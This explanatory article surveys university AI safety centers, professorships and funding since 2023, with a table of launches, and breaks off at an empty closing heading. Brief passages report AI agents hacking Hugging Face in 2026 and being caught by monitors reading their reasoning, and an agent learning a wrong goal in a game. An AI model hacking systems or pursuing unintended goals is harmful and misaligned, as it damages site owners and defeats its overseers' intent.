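# New University AI Safety Centers and Professorships Since 2023

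## What an academic AI safety center is, and what existed before 2023

Academic AI safety centers are university units where researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Only a handful existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Universities in many countries have since founded more, along with AI safety professorships and research programs, using money from philanthropists, governments and AI companies.

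Some observers see the new units as the start of a lasting discipline, while others expect many of them to disappear when their grants run out. Their survival depends largely on what each university has created, because a "center" can be either a unit that hires its own professors or a few colleagues with a shared interest and a coordinator.

### How a university creates something new

Permanent academic posts are normally in departments. A center brings together people from several departments to work on a subject. Such units are common. The 16 campuses of North Carolina's public university system had 237 centers and institutes in 2014, according to the UNC Board of Governors' *UNC Centers and Institutes Draft Report*.

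University centers vary widely in their powers. The University of Toronto (2015) sorts its units outside departments into four classes. Only a Class A unit may hold 51 percent or more of a professor's appointment and so manage that person's tenure and promotion. A Class B unit may hold at most 49 percent. Both need the approval of the university's Governing Council. A single faculty's council can approve a Class C unit, but that unit cannot hold any salaried appointment and normally does not administer research grants. A Class D unit is a group of scholars with a common research aim, and a department may be able to approve it alone. Units in all four classes are commonly called "Centre" or "Institute", so an outsider cannot infer the class from the name.

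Many universities also approve centers only for a limited time. Under the University of California's *Research Units*, a unit that spans several campuses cannot appoint faculty, and it dissolves at the end of each five-year term unless it requests and passes a review. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) ends a center after five years unless the campus reauthorizes it, though UCCS's *Review of Centers and Institutes* (2023) lets a center continue if the campus never starts the review. Ohio University's *Establishment and Review of Centers and Institutes* requires a vote of the trustees to found a center but describes centers as "temporary in nature".

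A tenure-track post binds the university for much longer. A department asks for the post, a dean or provost agrees to fund it, and the salary normally comes from the university's own budget. After about six years the holder either passes a review and becomes permanent, or leaves. From then on the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), whose standards many US universities have adopted, accepts three grounds for dismissal: adequate cause, financial exigency, and the closing of a program or department for educational reasons (DeCesare, *Academic Freedom, Tenure, and Program Discontinuance*, 2026). Universities do dismiss tenured professors by closing programs. The University of Nevada, Reno, closed 23 degree programs in 2010 and released nearly twenty tenured professors, according to AAUP's *Role of the Faculty in Conditions of Financial Exigency* (2025). A year later, the system's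 Las Vegas campus cut more than 300 positions and 18 degree programs without laying off anyone with tenure, which suggests that administrators will go to great lengths to spare these posts.

An endowed chair is funded indefinitely by a donor's invested gift, but the gift may be too small to cover the holder's salary. UC San Diego's *Endowed Chairs and Professorships* (2020) sets a minimum gift of $1 million for a chair on the general campus. That should yield about $40,000 a year at first, of which $25,000 goes to the holder's research and the rest to the department. At that rate, covering a $200,000 salary would take an endowment of around $5 million. A chair of the minimum size therefore adds an honor and a research allowance to a post that the university already pays for. The president of the University of California must approve each new chair, and holders now serve renewable terms of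 up to five years. With the donor's consent, the president can abolish a chair if its subject no longer fits the university's plans or if it has been vacant for three years and no holder is in prospect. Some named chairs are temporary from the start. Under the University of Minnesota's *University Endowed Chairs, Deanships, Directorships, Chairs, Professorships and Faculty Fellowships*, a donor can fund one for ten years by paying a tenth of the endowment annually.

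Grant-funded programs are the easiest to start. A professor finds a funder, the university signs the agreement and administers the money, and the work stops when the money runs out unless someone renews the grant. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, began with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research that took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy later recommended a renewal of $11,955,246 over five more years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). Russell already had a permanent post as a tenured professor at Berkeley, while the grants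 that launched and enlarged his center had end dates. Many of the newer centers also combine permanent posts with temporary grants.

### AI safety, AI alignment and responsible AI

Universities use three overlapping labels for the subject. The narrowest, AI alignment, means making AI systems pursue what people intend. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the standard illustration. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right rather than to collect the coin, but nobody could see this until the coin was somewhere else.

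AI safety includes alignment, but it also covers ways to limit harm from a system that has the wrong goals or a malicious user. Levine notes that when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026, investigators relied on transcripts of the agents reasoning in plain text about how to do it. Building monitors that read such text is AI safety work, and it can be useful even if no one has solved alignment.

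Responsible AI is broader still and includes fairness, privacy, transparency and ethics. In a well-known example from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software and found that it misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Some institutes work under all three labels. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, with 120 faculty and graduates from 34 faculties and departments, supports research on both safe and aligned AI and fairness.

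Any count of the field depends on which work is labeled AI safety. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) counted only work meant to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. When *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) updated the figures, one reader objected that its list left out American initiatives with "responsible AI" in their names and academics who work on safety more or less full time without calling it that.

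### The field before ChatGPT

By that narrow definition, the field had about 360 full-time researchers in September 2022, a figure McAleese rounded up to 400. CHAI was the largest university group, with about 25. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, had about ten. Several groups had formed around one professor: Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and Samuel Bowman at New York University (NYU) had about eight people each, David Krueger at Cambridge seven, and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology five. Carnegie Mellon had a lab of three and Charles University in Prague a group of two. Among policy groups, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had about ten people, and Cambridge's two centers, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had four and three. These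 groups add up to 85 people, a little under a quarter of the total. Most of the others worked at AI companies or nonprofits, or independently.

All of these numbers are rough. McAleese gave a range of 5 to 50 for CHAI alone, and cut the Leverhulme figure from ten to four after a reader pointed out how few of the staff worked on AI safety. The 2022 list also omits the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which dates from 2018 and has 20 people in McAleese's 2025 update. About a hundred university researchers is probably a fair guess for late 2022, with many more doing related work under other names. They were spread thinly across universities. *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, an undated list from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has 59 names at more than thirty institutions, and only Berkeley has more than four of them. The list reflects a somewhat later state of the field.

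### What changed in 2023

ChatGPT gave the general public access to a capable AI system, and warnings from well-known scientists followed within months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the most cited computer scientists alive. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed it. In November the British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European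 Union signed a joint declaration, and Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models.

Universities' reasons for responding are partly guesswork, but the incentives are easy to see. Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, surveyed the directors of 33 American engineering centers whose federal funding had ended. Many of the directors said that outside money and a prestigious sponsor's approval were important influences on university politics. AI safety had both by the end of 2023. The University of California forbids anyone to propose or continue a multicampus unit solely because outside funds are available, which suggests that the temptation exists. A center is also quick to set up, since a single faculty council can approve one, while a new professorship needs a salary, a search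 and a willing candidate.

Researchers also adopted the vocabulary. About 45 people listed "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022, and more than 300 did by 2025, according to McAleese's 2025 update. The count doesn't distinguish people who had entered the field from those who had presumably added the tag to describe work they were already doing.

### Telling a durable center from branding

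New centers raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A durable center outlives its first grant, its founders and the attention that led to its creation. Branding is a new name or announcement with little new money, staff or research behind it. Five questions help distinguish a durable center from branding.

Most centers begin on soft money, meaning time-limited grants or gifts, so the end of the first grant is the earliest real test of whether their funding will last. The engineering centers did fairly well. Williams and Lewis found that 27 of the 33 still existed after the National Science Foundation's ten or eleven years of support ended, although more than 80 percent had less money than before and 62 percent had lost faculty. Those centers had received support for about twice as long as a typical five-year grant lasts, and had drawn half or more of their budgets from other sources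 throughout. A young AI safety center with one donor starts from a weaker position.

Permanent posts matter because grants usually pay for postdoctoral researchers and support staff, who have to leave when the funds run out. A tenured professor stays and can apply for new grants and take on new students. The sign of a permanent post is a salary that the university has committed to pay. A chair awarded to someone already on the faculty may not add a post.

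A permanent post does not help a center if its holder resigns, and AI companies hire from the same small pool of researchers. A group built around one professor can disappear when that professor leaves. Bowman's alignment group at NYU, for example, was founded in 2022 and closed in 2024, according to McAleese's 2025 update. Larger units are also at risk, since UC San Diego may treat a failed search for a qualified new director as sufficient reason to close a research unit.

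Another question is whether a center's research is new. A university can create a center quickly by listing professors it already employs, and their papers will appear under the new name even if none of them has changed what they study. The University of California similarly asks anyone who proposes a multicampus unit what it will add that the existing structure cannot.

The last question is whether the host university treats the unit as its own, with salaries, space, courses and a successor when the founder steps down. Williams and Lewis wrote that the surviving engineering centers tended to have the university's commitment, a core of committed faculty and good leadership. They called this a qualitative judgment, and cause and effect are hard to separate because universities also tend to back centers that are already doing well.

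By late 2026, an outsider can assess only part of this for a center founded in 2024. A five-year grant awarded at the founding would run until 2029, when a first five-year review would also fall. An assistant professor who started in 2024 will come up for tenure around 2030. Missouri State University's *University Center Policy* gives a new center only three years to become self-sufficient, but even that deadline would not arrive until 2027. An outsider can now check whether the university has advertised and filled permanent posts, who pays the salaries, whether anyone has left, and how the members' papers compare with their earlier work.

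## What universities have set up since 2023

Since 2023, universities on four continents have launched centers, institutes and initiatives to work on safe, aligned or responsible AI. A few have AI safety as their main purpose. Others are alignment groups inside existing departments, or networks whose members stay at their home universities. The largest group consists of broad institutes for responsible or ethical AI, which seldom include AI safety among their stated aims.

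### Units with AI safety as their main purpose

The University of Cape Town (UCT) and the Global Centre on AI Governance, a policy research group, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in October 2025, according to UCT AI Initiative's *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025). At the launch, an official of Canada's International Development Research Centre described the hub as one of 13 labs in the international AI for Development programme. The founders planned three years of research, training and policy work, but IT-Online's report on the launch mentions no budget.

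The hub's founders use "AI safety" in an unusual sense. Jonathan Shock, the interim director of the university's wider AI Initiative, argued at the launch that global AI safety work had focused far more on existential risks than on how AI affects peace and security in African societies. His examples were election disinformation, surveillance and effects on the labor market. Most definitions of AI safety include disinformation and surveillance, which are misuses of AI, but not job losses.

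It is hard to tell how active the hub is. By late August 2026 the website of the UCT AI Initiative had a page for the hub, a closed call for a master's fellowship in "AI Governance and Harm Mapping", and news of a June workshop on computing infrastructure for Africa. The fellowship sounds like the hub's work, but the site does not separate the hub's activities from the wider initiative's. IT-Online's report names no director for the hub itself.

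The University of Hong Kong's Centre for AI and Cybersecurity Research is much newer. gHale (2026), in *Center for AI and Cybersecurity Research Launching*, reported on December 3 that the university was starting it with the Global Cybersecurity Alliance. Ho Chen, the university's chair in cybersecurity, is acting director. The center will study technologies, methods and governance frameworks for AI and cybersecurity. This work may or may not count as AI safety, which would include stopping attackers from hijacking an AI agent but not using AI to defend an ordinary company network.

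The Centre for AI Security and Safety in Norway has a clearer safety purpose but belongs to Simula, a research institute, rather than a university. Simula set it up in February 2026 and scheduled the official opening for April. Leon Moonen leads the half that studies deliberate attacks, and Michael Riegler leads the half that studies unintentional harm and the robustness of AI systems. Before the center started, Riegler and a colleague had already built Simpleaudit, an open-source tool for checking the safety of AI systems. The center is a poor guide to how university centers will fare, because a research institute employs its own researchers and does not depend on university departments for permanent posts.

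### Alignment groups inside existing departments

The AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI) at the University of Texas at Austin is a small alignment group whose stated purpose is to build a community of researchers who want the social impact of advanced AI to match human goals and values. UT Austin's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative* lists 13 faculty members. Three are computer scientists, including Scott Aaronson and Peter Stone, four work wholly or partly in philosophy, and two are linguists. The other four come from journalism, economics, information studies and business. The group researches alignment, safety and social impact, with an emphasis on how AI agents make decisions.

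The initiative also has a narrower aim, which Wolman (2025) describes in *Good Systems Scholar Refines Alignment Research to Ensure AI Better Reflects Human* as bringing academic researchers together with the AI safety movement that grew out of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a philosophy and community devoted to doing the most good with limited resources. Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science, co-leads the initiative and studies how AI systems infer people's preferences from their behavior. For example, a news feed that treats every click as approval will serve content that people later regret reading.

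In 2026 AHOI's website consisted of the membership list, a page for talks and a mailing list for people at the university. It listed no dedicated staff and no courses. Wolman calls AHOI an "institute", but "initiative", the word used on its own site, seems more accurate. It resembles the lightest class of unit in the University of Toronto's scheme. Wolman describes it as a two-year project under a grant from Coefficient Giving. The 13 members already had university posts, so most would presumably stay in Austin if the initiative closed.

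The University of Toronto has added AI safety work to an existing institute. Goldberg (2026) reported in January that the foundation Good Ventures had given US$700,000 for Geoffrey Hinton to continue his AI safety work through the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Hinton has concentrated on educating the public about AI's risks since leaving the private sector in 2023, so the gift may pay for more advocacy than research. The institute has also given named chairs to two AI safety researchers, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, according to the university's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. Donors who fund an existing institute do not have to wait for a university to approve and staff a new center.

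### Responsible AI institutes

Institutes with a broad scope tend to be bigger and to promise more. The University of Maryland launched its Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute (AIM) in 2024 under the computer scientist Hal Daumé III, with associate directors for education and research. More than 100 faculty members already studied or taught AI. Maryland Today's *UMD Launches Institute Focused on Ethical AI Development* lists the university's planned additions: new majors and minors, graduate degrees, a computing cluster, chaired professorships, postdoctoral fellowships and more faculty. It gives no number of posts, budget or dates, so it is difficult to hold the university to these plans. The money was to come from the university itself, research grants, gifts and industry.

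The University of Nebraska announced its AI Institute in February 2026 and expected its regents to give final approval in June. The co-directors are Santosh Pitla, an agricultural engineer who works on farm robots, and Adrian Wisnicki, a professor of English. The institute coordinates work across the university's campuses in fields from healthcare to national security, with support from Google and the Nebraska Research Initiative, a state research fund. Wisnicki spoke of AI's threats to the environment, society and students' intellectual development, but the word "safety" does not appear in the announcement.

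The Danish government funds the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society (CAISA), which opened on May 9, 2025, with 50.7 million kroner (about $7.5 million) for three years. The "S" stands for "Society", although the initials make the center easy to mistake for a safety institute. The University of Copenhagen leads the center with Aalborg University, and three other Danish universities contribute researchers. The University of Copenhagen's *New national centre to strengthen responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists ten chief researchers, including the center's head, the political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen.

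University Post's *New AI centre launches at University of Copenhagen* reports that CAISA began with a couple of desks in a faculty's old reception area. Adler-Nissen expected to have 20 people within a couple of months and was recruiting postdoctoral researchers. Four pilot projects had already started, including one on how people use generative AI in everyday life and what Danes think of public institutions using it. Adler-Nissen also promised short briefings for officials and companies that have no time for academic papers, along with long-term "moonshot" projects on democratic AI and digital sovereignty. This work is useful to a government that is buying AI systems, but little of it concerns accidents or loss of control.

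The University of Oxford launched its Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) in 2024 as part of its Institute for Ethics in AI. The lab's director, the philosopher Philipp Koralus, wants to build a "philosophy-to-code pipeline" that turns ideas such as reason, decentralization and human autonomy into open-source software. The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit, supported the lab's founding and endowed Koralus's professorship, according to the university's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*. Most new centers lack a lasting post like this. The university also said that the lab would eventually move into a new humanities building, then due to open in autumn 2025.

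Maryland, Nebraska, Copenhagen and Oxford all launched their institutes without listing AI safety among the aims. The closest Maryland's announcement comes is citing the title of President Joe Biden's executive order on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Some of the researchers may still work on safety. Maryland's new institute, for instance, was to draw on the university's existing, federally funded institute for trustworthy AI. But an institute that covers everything from farming to elections can meet its founding aims without doing any safety research.

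Several smaller launches follow the same pattern:

- The University of Cincinnati opened a Center for Explainable, Ethical, and Trustworthy AI in its philosophy department in autumn 2025. Its director, an assistant professor, told WYSO's *Humanities-focused AI center launches at the University of Cincinnati* (2025) that it would be a forum on how people should use AI in classrooms and everyday life.
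- Hong Kong Baptist University opened an AI Media Centre in its School of Communication on January 30, 2026. It studies AI's effects on people, society and behavior, according to The Standard's *HKBU launches HK's first AI Media Centre*.
- Santa Clara University (2026) established a center for applied AI and "human potential" in April with a gift from Debora Shoquist, an Nvidia executive. The university did not disclose the sum, which a person familiar with the gift put at nearly $25 million, as Government Technology reported.
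- A center for AI and robotics opened in September 2026 with the promise of "ethical, inclusive and human-centred" research in healthcare, manufacturing and public services, according to Sheffield Hallam University's *Centre of Excellence in AI and Robotics launched to tackle global challenges* (2026).
- GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has joined universities in Greater Manchester to study how people and AI can work together. The University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre* mentions the future of work and national security as its main concerns.

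### Networks whose members stay at home

A network can start faster than a center because its members keep their existing jobs. New York's Center for AI Responsibility and Research, for example, will draw on more than 80 researchers who remain at their own institutions, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, founded the Alignment Project to support alignment research by outside scientists without creating a center. The project offers grants, access to computing and mentoring by the institute's researchers, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI promised $7.5 million in February 2026, as reported in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million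 to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026), which calls the project one of the largest dedicated funds for independent AI safety research.

In Canada, the research organization CIFAR runs a funding program for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects had joined the Alignment Project and would receive up to $165,000 a year. Such grants pay for AI safety research, but they do not oblige a university to keep anyone on afterwards.

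The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. DigiChina's early assessment, *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, found no clear indication that it was a formal government office or that it would have a secretariat. Tsinghua was the main contact, and the website was only in English and full of broken links. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called CnAISDA's emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI, but expected it to face substantial challenges at home.

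In any case, a poor website is weak evidence about Chinese research. Most of the country's AI safety groups are at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which uses figures from the consultancy Concordia AI. A search for new centers would miss many of these groups, because a professor can start safety research in an existing lab without launching a center.

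In September 2026 the Mellon Foundation gave Emory University $1.8 million, partly to support the Atlanta Interdisciplinary AI Network, which works on AI ethics (Emory News, *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research*, 2026).

### The largest gifts of 2026

The chipmaker Nvidia appears to have made the year's largest pledge to academic AI safety. In October it promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents (Carrillo, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, 2026). The pledge consists of computing capacity, not grant payments (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026), so universities cannot use it to pay salaries. Imperial College London, one of the recipients, had not said which projects or departments would benefit.

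Carrillo names two research labs as further recipients, possibly the two that UKRI, Britain's public research funder, launched in June with £60 million. University College London leads one, which will work on open-source AI for widely available hardware. Oxford leads the other, which will look for ways to train AI without vast central computing facilities. If they are the same labs, part of the year's largest safety pledge will go to groups that UKRI founded to make AI more capable and more widely available, though they could still use the computing for safety research.

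The largest funding commitment is probably the $55 million from an alumnus and New York State for the New York center, which Binghamton University announced in *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026).

Gifts for computing and AI in general were far larger. Carnegie Mellon's $500 million gift for computer science was about nine times New York's (Carnegie Mellon University, *$500M Gift Will Fuel Next Era of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon*, 2026). The University of Southern California received $200 million for AI research (Medzerian, *Mark and Mary Stevens give $200M for AI research across USC*, 2026). An anonymous couple also gave money to the AI institute at Tufts, whose engineering dean spoke of technologies with "positive societal impact" (Tufts University, *A gift to the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence funds university-wide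 discovery*, 2026). Some of this money may reach safety researchers, but the donors gave mainly to support AI as a whole.

Anthropic's stock market listing could change the proportions. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity. It is unknown how much of that will go to universities.

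### How many of the launches concern AI safety

The table lists the 17 university units and networks described above. It leaves out Simula, which is not a university, and Toronto's institute, which predates 2023.

| Name | Host | Date | Backer | Sum | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Cape Town | Oct 2025 | AI for Development programme | Not given | AI's effects on African peace and security |
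| Centre for AI and Cybersecurity Research | Hong Kong | Dec 2026 | Global Cybersecurity Alliance | Not given | AI and cybersecurity |
| AI+Human Objectives Initiative | UT Austin | By Nov 2025 | Coefficient Giving | Two-year grant | Alignment, safety, social impact |
| AIM | Maryland | 2024 | University, grants, gifts, industry | Not given | Responsible AI, teaching |
| HAI Lab | Oxford | 2024 | Cosmos Institute | Not given | Philosophy in software |
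| CAISA | Copenhagen and Aalborg | May 2025 | Danish government | DKK 50.7 million | AI in a democratic society |
| Center for Explainable, Ethical, and Trustworthy AI | Cincinnati | Autumn 2025 | Not given | Not given | Ethical use of AI |
| AI Media Centre | Hong Kong Baptist | Jan 2026 | Not given | Not given | AI's social effects |
| AI Institute | Nebraska | Feb 2026 | Google, Nebraska Research Initiative | Not given | Responsible AI in many sectors |
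| Cunningham Shoquist Center | Santa Clara | Apr 2026 | Debora Shoquist | Nearly $25 million (unofficial) | Applied AI |
| Centre of Excellence in AI and Robotics | Sheffield Hallam | Sept 2026 | Not given | Not given | Human-centered AI and robotics |
| Human-AI research centre | Greater Manchester universities | By Nov 2026 | GCHQ | Not given | People and AI working together |
| Center for AI Responsibility and Research | New York institutions | Jan 2026 | Alumnus, New York State | $55 million | AI safety and security |
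| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | By Feb 2026 | UK government, OpenAI and others | $7.5 million from OpenAI | Alignment |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program | CIFAR | Grants in Feb 2026 | CIFAR | $1 million | AI safety |
| CnAISDA | Chinese institutions | By June 2025 | Not given | Not given | AI safety and development |
| Atlanta Interdisciplinary AI Network | Emory | Grant in Sept 2026 | Mellon Foundation | Part of $1.8 million | Ethical AI |

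Five of the 17 have AI safety or alignment as their main subject. Of these, only the Austin initiative is inside a single university. The other four are networks: New York's center, CnAISDA, the Alignment Project and the Canadian program, the last two of which are in effect grant programs. The Cape Town and Hong Kong centers cover safety in part, and the remaining ten are about responsible, ethical or applied AI. Fewer than five would count under McAleese's definition, which is limited to existential risk.

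These proportions are only a rough guide, because no complete census of university AI safety units exists. McAleese's 2025 list is perhaps the closest, but it covers a narrower field and includes companies and nonprofits. The table has no entries from Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea or Australia, although Singapore's government named a center at Nanyang Technological University as its national AI safety institute in 2024. The table also favors institutes with a broad scope, because it was built from announcements and universities rarely announce that a professor and a few students have started working on alignment. The true share of safety work is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

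## Three views of what the growth amounts to

Some observers expect the new centers and professorships to last. Others see mostly new names for existing work. A third group accepts that the efforts are sincere but thinks universities are the wrong place for them. Few of these people have written about the new centers. Most were discussing academic research in general, or where a young researcher should work, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a center.

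### Universities are building institutions that will last

Universities tend to outlive companies and governments, and optimists expect the centers and professorships they create to do the same. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that well-designed institutions "endure long after any single contributor is gone". It urges universities to pay researchers at every level more equally instead of competing with technology companies for a few stars. Its examples of strong institutions are the collaboration that first detected gravitational waves, the Broad Institute for genomics, and Google DeepMind. Because DeepMind belongs to a company, these examples are better evidence for the durability of well-run organizations than for that of universities.

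The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part 3* argues more specifically that few companies can pay for research that takes a decade to produce results, and that even those companies' budgets rise and fall with the market. In its view, a university is better placed to follow an AI system for years after its release and learn how it affects society.

But a university's age is a poor guide to how long any one unit inside it will last. Oxford has been teaching for more than nine hundred years, yet its Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Long-term research also needs long-term funding, and the alignment initiative in Austin has only a two-year grant.

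Permanent posts are a better reason for optimism, because their holders can train one cohort of students after another. *AI x-risk reduction*, a forum post by a researcher who chose academia over industry, lists the job security of tenure as one of academia's advantages. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave (2024) argued that a PhD teaches people to develop and judge research ideas, and that independent research and engineering jobs usually teach these skills much less well. He wrote that the field is short of people who can lead research, which requires these skills. Gleave had no obvious interest in promoting universities, since he founded FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit outside them.

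Many of these students will leave. Kothari, Wu and colleagues write in *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (2026) that American universities train many of the PhD students private labs depend on. Schneier and Sanders cite a study in which young, highly cited researchers were especially likely to move to industry. Whether this counts as failure depends on the aim, since a graduate who joins a company's safety team leaves the center but still works on AI safety.

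The optimists' remaining argument is that independence from AI companies becomes more valuable as the companies grow. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a vice provost at the National University of Singapore, and his colleague Loy want universities to counterbalance private interests by auditing models and checking companies' claims. They cite evidence that corporate research favors alignment and testing before release over problems that appear afterwards, such as bias. The Linux Foundation adds that regulators and the public will not trust safety tests written by the systems' own developers. New York's center has a remit to do independent safety testing, Daws (2026) reported in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*.

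People who know the companies from inside have given this argument some support. A former OpenAI researcher said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. In Zaske's *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*, Surya Ganguli of Stanford complained of "walls of secrecy" around the leading companies and contrasted them with a university's mission to share what it learns.

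University researchers are less independent than this suggests. A 2020 analysis covered tenure-track AI researchers at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Nearly 60 percent of those with known funding sources had taken money from large technology companies, according to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*. Researchers also need access to the companies' models, and Chesterman and Loy note that many at poorer universities rely on free versions that a company can restrict or withdraw at any time.

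A tenured professor who has taken a company's money can still publish a finding the company dislikes and keep the job, which the company's own employees cannot count on. The argument from independence is therefore much stronger for a center with permanent posts than for one that depends on grants.

### Much of the growth is branding

Critics in AI ethics made this charge years before ChatGPT. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused technology companies of "ethics washing". He said they funded academic research to create the illusion of action and stall real regulation (Times Higher Education, *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*, 2019). Later that year The Intercept (2019) published an insider's critique of academic work on "ethical AI". It reported that many universities and new institutes had taken the industry's money, and that current or former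 technology executives headed most of these organizations. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan and colleagues, 2022) described ethics boards, ethics teams and research grants as parts of a new industrial agenda.

Much of the money for AI safety comes from elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers believe that AI could cause a global catastrophe, so they have little to gain from research that only looks useful. But sincere donors can also narrow what a field studies. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a paper by Princeton researchers, describes how the AI safety community spreads its ideas through career advice, online forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Universities that adopt the community's vocabulary may also adopt its judgment of which problems matter.

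In *More collegiate FOMO*, Emily Bender (2024), a linguist at the University of Washington, blames the universities more than the companies. She describes a season of near-identical AI announcements, including her own university's, each with an obligatory mention of ethics. She finds it hard to fault colleagues for describing their interests in whatever way lets them apply for the available funding. She objects that funding for all kinds of inquiry now goes through computer science, which she thinks has had too much money for decades. She would rather universities responded to AI by funding basic research in every discipline, especially the humanities and social sciences.

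Ohio State University offers a small example of how universities follow donors. In March 2026, its senior director of foundation engagement presented the open grant programs of Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving to faculty, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026). The seminar is consistent with the critics' suspicion that professors rewrite old projects in the donors' terms, but also with professors using the grants to start new work.

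Other academics worry about what the new vocabulary crowds out. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a Daily Nous guest post on outside research money, gives the example of self-driving cars, where research on how to use them accountably could replace the question of whether anyone needs them. The equivalent in AI safety would be to study how to make a more powerful system safe without asking whether to build it. *AI expertise inflation*, from UKAIS, a British association of information-systems academics, argues that people mistake closeness to the topic for expertise in it. The association is defending its own discipline's claim to the subject, but it has a point about institutes that count a hundred professors from every faculty as AI researchers.

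*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 forum post, argued that the field had to become a respected academic discipline. A commenter named Steven, who wanted more safety research and was drawing up his own list of projects, was wary of endowing professorships. He suspected that if a donor endowed one in the safety of highly capable AI, the university would spend the money on "whatever their professors would have been doing anyway" and add the word "safety" to its press releases. He did not object to funding a particular project by a professor such as Stuart Russell, because a donor could judge it on its merits.

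If Steven is right, donors have to choose between an endowed chair, which lasts but gives them little say over the research, and a project grant, which lets them choose the research but runs out. A university could therefore end up with a lasting chair that adds nothing to AI safety, or with useful research that soon stops because the grant has ended.

Researchers accused of renaming their work as AI safety may have been doing AI safety all along. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a simple definition under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, and notes that many safety researchers describe their field more narrowly. Under the simple definition, a fairness researcher who joins a safety center and calls their existing work AI safety is naming it correctly, so the new label isn't dishonest. But the center has added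 nothing unless the researcher goes on to do something different.

Some grants pay for researchers to move into AI safety from other subjects. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $94,600 to free Anqi Liu, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, from some teaching so that she could explore and prepare for AI safety work. The grant also covered an AI safety retreat for Liu and her PhD students, according to Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins University — Course Buyouts*. The sum is small, and one case is not enough to tell how common such moves are.

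Critics also expect centers without posts of their own to fade when their grants end. Most of the American engineering centers did not fade when their grants ended, but they had about a decade to find other sponsors, and few AI safety centers will have that long.

### Universities are the wrong place for urgent work

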